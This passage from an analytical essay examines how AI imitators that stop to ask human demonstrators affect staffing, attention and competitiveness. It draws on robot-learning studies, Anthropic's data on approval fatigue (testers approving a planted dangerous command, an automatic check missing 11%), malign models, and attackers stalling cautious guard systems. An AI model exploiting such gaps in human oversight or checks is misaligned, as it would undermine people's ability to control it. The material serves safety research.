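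| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Average robot idle time (steps) | Card pairs found | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | – | – | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 38.4 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 37.1 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 25.8 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

Even with ThriftyDAgger, the participants controlled a robot on about half of the steps. At that rate, one person could serve at most six robots.

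The card game gives some idea of how the interruptions affected the participants' other work. ThriftyDAgger left them 31% more free steps than LazyDAgger (about 171 compared with 131), but they found 58% more pairs. Fewer interruptions seem to have made the free time more useful, although scores varied widely between participants. Participants also reported less frustration and mental effort with these two methods than with the other two.

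ThriftyDAgger does not always take less of a person's time than LazyDAgger. In training on the ring task, it averaged 0.88 interruptions and 43.6 human actions per attempt, compared with 1.46 interruptions and 13.2 actions for LazyDAgger. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger's burden is smaller only if a switch takes longer than about 52 actions. But the robot it trained later succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger's.

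ThriftyDAgger's users choose in advance how often they are willing to be interrupted, and the system sets its thresholds to match. With a target of 1% of steps, it switched to human control on 1.15% of steps because the situation was unfamiliar and on 0.79% because it was risky, nearly 2% in total. Setting a target protects the people on call, but the robot acts alone in any situation that falls just below the thresholds. The Bayesian imitator has no target rate. Its designers choose the level of caution, α, and the number of questions depends on that choice.

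The imitator could still use longer interventions, for example by leaving the demonstrator in control for the next ten steps after each query. She would choose up to ten times as many actions, but she would have to catch up on the situation less often. The guarantee that the true model probably stays in the top set would hold, because the demonstrator would still choose every action that changes the weights.

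When the imitator never restarts, catching up on the history can take the demonstrator far longer than answering the question. Suppose the imitator has been writing to a client for a year and asks the sales representative about one reply. She has to find out what it has promised in her name. If this raises the time per answer from two minutes to five, the 1,000 copies keep 75 people busy instead of 30. If she skips the reading, she answers faster but without knowing the client, whereas the theory assumes that the demonstrator takes the whole history into account.

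### Deciding who gets help first

When there are more requests than people, someone has to choose which to answer. Hoque, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors. They scored each method by its return on human effort, which is the fleet's total reward divided by one plus the time people spend helping, multiplied by the number of people per robot. Adding one avoids dividing by zero.

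For example, suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 500 tasks, and the supervisors spend 5,000 steps helping. The experiments count human time in hundreds of steps, so the return is 0.1 × 500/51, or 0.98. If the supervisors had spent half as many steps, the return would be 1.92.

The best method sends people first to stuck robots, then to the most uncertain ones, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. During an initial period it ignores the stuck robots, because a person teaches the fleet more by controlling a working robot than by resetting one that will soon fail again. Its return was up to 8.8 times that of the other methods.

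The measure leaves out much of what the people on call experience, including the time they spend waiting for requests. The simulation uses trained programs as supervisors and assumes that they always understand the situation and switch between robots instantly. In a test with four real robot arms and two human supervisors, the best method's advantage was small. Hoque, Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which can make a robot uncertain when it does not need help.

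An uncertain robot follows its own policy if it gets no supervisor, so a fleet can run with ten people however many robots are uncertain. But the Bayesian imitator's guarantees require an answer to every query.

An earlier estimate for reinforcement learning was more pessimistic. In *Trial without Error* (2018), William Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a game-playing agent for about four hours and block disastrous actions, then trained a program to imitate the person's blocking. The program prevented every disaster when the disasters were simple to recognise, but they concluded that harder environments would take an infeasible amount of human labour. Examples take a long time to collect because dangerous moments are rare. If one step in 100,000 is dangerous and the program needs 1,000 examples, a person who spends a second on each step has to watch for more than three years without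 a break.

### Approval that becomes automatic

Software agents now ask their users many questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation for an action.

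Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This could work for a user who follows one agent closely, but a person on call for dozens of copies cannot watch them all.

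Approving requests can become a habit, so that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

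Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on programming tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with that check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. It is harder to attribute the decline within sessions to these factors. In the staffing example, each person answers about 25 questions an hour and so reaches 50 after two hours.

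If the decline comes from tiredness, breaks should help. Driverless-car companies rely heavily on breaks. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires its assistants to take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes they work, and Waymo's assistants can log out whenever they are tired. But if people approve requests because the last 50 were harmless, a rested person will do the same.

The content of the question also seems to matter. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A Bayesian imitator asks only when plausible models disagree, so many of its questions concern real choices, as the plans do. But if α is very small, even models with almost no weight can trigger questions. A plant operator might then have to confirm hundreds of times that a valve should stay closed, because some improbable model predicts otherwise. These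 questions resemble routine permission requests and could train the operator to answer without looking.

A successful imitator may instead ask too few questions to keep a person occupied. If its query probability falls as 1/√t, a copy that makes 60 decisions an hour asks about once every 17 hours after a million steps. A person on call for that copy alone would go whole shifts without a question, then have to answer one that earlier answers hadn't settled. Pooling many copies keeps people occupied, but they then rarely know the history of the copy that is asking.

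Wrong answers do more damage to an imitator than to a system that only takes advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An imitator would also learn from such an answer, and one wrong answer could permanently eliminate the true model.

### When people know they are being asked

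When the imitator asks a question, the demonstrator learns that it was unsure. She may think harder than she normally would at work, or hurry to get back to what she was doing. Employers add pressure too. Waymo measures its remote assistants partly by how long they take to handle a request, which a driver at a junction doesn't have to think about. Interruptions therefore make it hard to satisfy the fairness condition behind the theorems about whole histories.

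The effect is worse if the question comes with a suggested answer. Remote assistants for self-driving cars often confirm a proposal from the car, and an agent's permission request shows the command it would run. If the demonstrator accepts suggestions without thinking, the imitator is partly learning from its own answers.

The earlier example with three models shows how this misleads the imitator. Model B, the true one, has a weight of 0.35 and gives the demonstrator a 50% chance of going left. Suppose the imitator takes its suggestions from the leading model, A, so that 70% of them are to go left, and the demonstrator accepts 86% of the suggestions automatically, as often as the testers approved the dangerous command. She is then recorded going left 67% of the time. The proof of Theorem 2 requires that 1 divided by B's weight not rise on average, but after one answer it rises from 2.86 to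 an average of 3.04, so the evidence tends to favour A even though B is right.

Designers can avoid this by asking for the action without suggesting one, although each answer then takes longer. They can also send the demonstrator some ordinary decisions at random, so that she cannot infer from a question that the imitator is uncertain. Sending one decision in 100 at random would raise the query rate in the staffing example from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and the number of people busy from 30 to 50.

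## Whether an imitator that stops to ask can compete

An imitator that asks for help prevents harm only if people use it in place of something more dangerous. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen hoped that many fast imitations of people could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. To do that, they would have to keep up with systems that don't stop to ask for help.

### The demonstrator's level as a ceiling

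An imitator tries to act as its demonstrator would, so it doesn't look for better actions. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator also never takes an action that the demonstrator has zero probability of taking, however good that action is.

The reward-seeking Golden Handcuffs agent can outperform its mentors in familiar situations, but Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it also refuses good actions that no mentor would take. Suppose the agent runs a warehouse where no mentor has ever dispatched more than 1,000 parcels in an hour. A short program can detect the 1,001st parcel in an hour, so if L is large enough, the agent will never dispatch that parcel before a mentor has done so. The agent can still make improvements that only a long program can describe.

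Cohen's post suggests that speed and numbers could make up for imitators being limited to human-level skill. Forethought's interview study *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of each worker, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Such a company would have 900 times the original labour without any gain in skill.

Asking questions removes much of this speed advantage. Suppose a person needs a minute for each decision and the imitator needs two seconds. If the imitator queries at 1.5% of decisions and each answer takes two minutes, waiting adds an average of 1.8 seconds per decision. The imitator is then about 16 times as fast as the person, instead of 30. At a query rate of 4%, it is about 9 times as fast. Faster computers can't remove this limit, because even an imitator that decided instantly would be only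 33 times as fast at the 1.5% rate. At that rate, thirty copies of the two-second imitator would do the work of about 470 people, but they would keep about 14 people busy answering questions.

Developers can also raise the limit on an imitator's performance by improving the demonstrator. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, Christiano describes a person who uses one AI for basic motions while producing the data that trains another AI to combine them. The second AI then imitates a person with tools, and its performance rises with theirs. But its guarantees are also relative to the person and the tools together, so they are no better than the tools. A demonstrator can also spend a day on each decision, and the imitator can learn to make the same decision in seconds, but every query to the demonstrator then takes a day.

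Another route is to let a reward-seeking learner improve on an imitator while staying close to it, but Cohen and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this constraint does not reliably control an advanced learner. If Cohen and Hutter are right that imitation probably poses no extinction risk, some developers may accept the limit on an imitator's performance in exchange for that safety. Their competitors would have to accept it too, though. Cohen concedes in a post that somebody would still have to convince every serious laboratory to stick to imitation, a challenge he calls neither trivial nor hopeless.

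### The cost of predicting people in detail

A program that plans delivery routes needs a map, but one that imitates a dispatcher also needs to know the dispatcher's habits. In an Arbital essay, Christiano calls prediction a "very roundabout way" to solve the problems that people solve.

A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that creating an imitation accurate enough to be safe would probably take more computation and research than creating an AI of human-level ability. The commenter's reasons were that far fewer programs are accurate imitations than are capable agents, and that the training data are more specific and more expensive. The commenter was less sure that imitations would also take more computation to run.

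Cohen replied that the two tasks looked about equally hard. A reward-seeking agent has to model the world, which contains people, and an imitator has to model people, who have their own models of the world. The agent also has to spend time planning.

The commenter answered that an agent can model people as coarsely as its task allows, whereas an imitator has to reproduce quirks and biases that have nothing to do with the task. A dangerous agent could therefore arrive well before a safe imitator. The commenter cited multiplayer video games, where reward-seeking programs reached human level before imitators did. Cohen thought games were a special case, because a program can assume that the other players play much as it does, which gives it a model of them with almost no extra work. He agreed that an agent needs far less than an imitator does to play chess, and somewhat less to drive. But he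 expected the gap to be small for a task such as taking over the world, which requires a model of how people reason strategically. He also thought a good imitator's remaining errors would mostly be about quirks, which are safe to get wrong.

The development of language models since then partly supports each side. As Cohen and colleagues note, every leading language model starts from a purely predictive model, so predicting human text turned out to be an early step towards capable AI. But developers then train these models further with rewards, which they would have little reason to do if prediction alone were enough. A model that predicts text well may also still be far less accurate than safety requires.

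The imitator also has to ask about the demonstrator's quirks. If its top models disagree about whether a sales representative ends emails with "Best wishes" or "Kind regards", the minimum rule leads it to ask, even though the choice doesn't matter to clients. Designers can avoid this by having the imitator predict only the decisions that matter, as in the simulated travel agency. The guarantees then cover only those decisions, so if ordinary software writes the emails, the guarantees don't limit what it writes.

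### Running many models at every step

Commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano raised a problem with computation that would remain even if the imitator made few queries. Training a neural network is similar to searching for the single most probable model, and he expected efficient learners in general to run one model most of the time. Under Kosoy's rule, the computation per step would grow by a factor of ε/δ, the ratio of the malign models' weight to the true model's.

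A query happens once and removes at least one model, but the computation recurs at every step, because checking whether the models agree requires running them all. The imitator can therefore need just as much computation in periods when it asks nothing. With 100 models in the top set, a competitor with the same computers could run 100 copies of a single model for each copy of the imitator. If the imitator needed 2¹⁰⁰ times the computation of a single model, it could not run at all.

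The imitator in Cohen's 2019 post avoids this burden because its operators freeze the one best-supported model, which he expected to be quick to run. But the frozen imitator has no other models to compare with that one, so it has no signal that it should ask.

Kosoy replied that efficient algorithms probably don't run every model but can consider several plausible ones. Her example was the malign model, which is efficient by assumption and still takes account of two possible worlds, its own and the one it is attacking. Christiano doubted that this helps, because nobody knows how to write such an algorithm. The malign model also has to consider only a short list of possibilities, whereas the imitator's list has to be broad enough to include the truth.

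Kosoy also suggested training a second network, for each prediction, to give the opposite answer. Developers would compare how long the two networks took to train or how large their parameters were. If the opposite answer is nearly as easy to learn, the data have not settled the question and the imitator should ask the demonstrator. With this method, the imitator searches for one credible model that disagrees instead of keeping a long list of models. But training a network for every decision could take more computation than running a hundred existing ones, and an easily learned model that disagrees might not resemble the true model.

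Designers could also run the full top set only for decisions with serious consequences, but they would then have to identify those decisions in advance. The minimum rule is attractive mainly because it doesn't require that.

### When every system stops at once

Christiano also asked whether it is safe for a system to wait for an answer. If many cautious systems meet the same unfamiliar situation, they might all stop at once. Kosoy's rule assumes that asking the user can never make safe behaviour unsafe, and she wrote that this assumption "can and should be questioned".

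A low average query rate gives no protection against this. Suppose a million copies each make one decision a minute and query the demonstrator at one decision in 10,000. If the queries are spread evenly, about 100 arrive each minute, and at two minutes per answer they keep 200 people busy. Theorem 1 also permits a pattern in which no copy asks anything for 9,999 minutes and then all of them ask in the same minute. The average is the same, but the 200 people need almost a week to answer the million questions.

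Sharing answers helps if one answer resolves the uncertainty for every copy. It helps less if the same event looks different to each copy, or if the models differ so slightly that it takes dozens of answers to tell them apart.

Stopping at the same time is worse for systems that have competitors. Waymo's cars blocked streets when they waited for answers during the San Francisco power cut, but no rival was trying to exploit the delay. If cautious systems guarded a computer network, an attacker could create an unprecedented situation to make them stop while the attacker's own systems kept running. The guards could keep running if they had a default action for unanswered questions, but the attacker could plan for that action.

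Kosoy proposed avoiding this situation by starting with one AI project that would research how to organize the world, instead of with trillions of robots under human oversight. She expected the project to find a better solution than people could devise. A research project can usually wait for a person to answer its questions, and a single project needs few people on call. But the proposal doesn't address what happens if other developers deploy their own robots before the project has finished.

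### AI systems as mentors

Another AI system could answer the questions in seconds and, given enough computers, serve a million copies at once. In the example of the imitator that takes two seconds per decision, an answer in four seconds instead of two minutes would restore a speed of 29 times the person's. Ebtekar and Cohen allow mentors to be either people or trusted AI policies. They also suggest that more powerful mentors could raise the limit on the imitator's ability, if formal verification (mathematical proof about a program's behaviour) can establish that those mentors are safe.

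The guarantee requires that no mentor ever causes the bad event, even after taking over from another policy. A good record doesn't establish this. A driving program that has never crashed on its own may still crash if it takes over at full speed on an icy bend that it would have approached slowly. Developers would have to test or verify the mentor in situations it would not have created itself.

Adding mentors can strengthen the guarantee on the agent's ability but weaken the one on its safety, especially if a new mentor is brilliant but reckless. The agent learns to do about as well as the best mentor it calls on often enough, but it may cause any bad event that even one mentor has caused.

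AI mentors have one theoretical advantage over people, who are not short programs. If all the mentors are short programs and L is large enough, the Golden Handcuffs agent never takes an action that every mentor rules out, and nobody has to describe the bad events. But the required L doubles with each additional bit in the mentors' programs. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters is 16 billion bits long, so unless a much shorter program can generate it, L would have to be at least 2 to the power of 16 billion.

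Using a language model as the mentor raises a further difficulty, because language models normally give every possible next word some probability, however small. No action then has probability zero, so a guarantee about actions the mentor never takes applies to no actions. Developers can set the probability of the least likely words to zero, or estimate how often the mentor does harm. In the staffing example, where copies ask 900 questions an hour, a mentor that gives one disastrous answer in a million would give one about every 46 days.

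The same applies to automatic checks that only refuse actions. Anthropic's check did far better than the human testers, but it still let through 11% of dangerous commands, so it falls far short of preventing every disaster.

An AI mentor also has to know things that the imitator doesn't. If both learned from the same data, the situations that are unfamiliar to one are probably unfamiliar to the other. The mentor could be an imitator that asks a person when its models disagree. Then, as long as each keeps its true model in its top set, both the mentor and the imitator that learns from it give probability zero to any action the person never takes. If each has a 1% risk of losing its true model, the overall risk is at most 2%. If the mentor answered nine in ten of the imitator's questions without asking a person, the staffing example would need three people instead of 30. Such a mentor also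 makes the modelling problem easier, because the developers have its program and can put it on the imitator's list of models. They would gain from an imitator only if the mentor were too slow or expensive to do all the work itself.

### Agents that ask little

In 2026, developers widely use agents that do a whole task before anyone looks at it. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and others can review it before it becomes part of a project. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of all pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. In the typical case Rojas describes, a developer types a short instruction and finds a finished change in the review queue minutes later.

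This growth shows that many people prefer checking a result to answering questions along the way. We can't tell from it how many questions the agents asked, because a pull request counts the same whether the agent asked ten or none.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) measured what happens after projects accept such changes. The study followed 6,774 accepted pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 from people in the same popular open-source projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes.

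Much of the extra repair work therefore took computing time rather than programmers' time, which makes it harder for a system that asks to compete. Suppose such a system queries at 1.5% of decisions and each answer takes two minutes, so that people spend an average of 1.8 seconds per decision. An agent that never asks takes up the same amount of their time if it makes one extra mistake in 2,000 decisions and each takes a person an hour to repair. If the agent repairs 70% of these mistakes without help, it can make more than three times as many for the same amount of human time. Barnett compared agents with people, so the study can't show how many fixes agents would have avoided by asking. Mistakes in code are also unusually easy to catch and undo, because a team can test a change before using it and restore the old version afterwards. Neither is possible with an email to a client or an opened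 valve.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's figures seem to show a great deal of human involvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and found that people remain involved even where AI automates parts of the work. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of the laboratory's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later, in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is compatible with people taking part in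 most changes.

The 88% is a share of changes, not steps, so it is not a query rate. If an agent has an independent 1.5% chance of needing a person at each step, a change that takes 140 steps has an 88% chance of needing a person at least once. The figure is therefore compatible with the query rate that Cohen and colleagues measured in their travel agency, but also with a much higher rate if changes take fewer steps, or a much lower one if they take more. It may also include help the agent never requested, since an engineer who reads along can correct a mistake the agent had no doubts about. An imitator gets that kind of help only if somebody watches it between questions.
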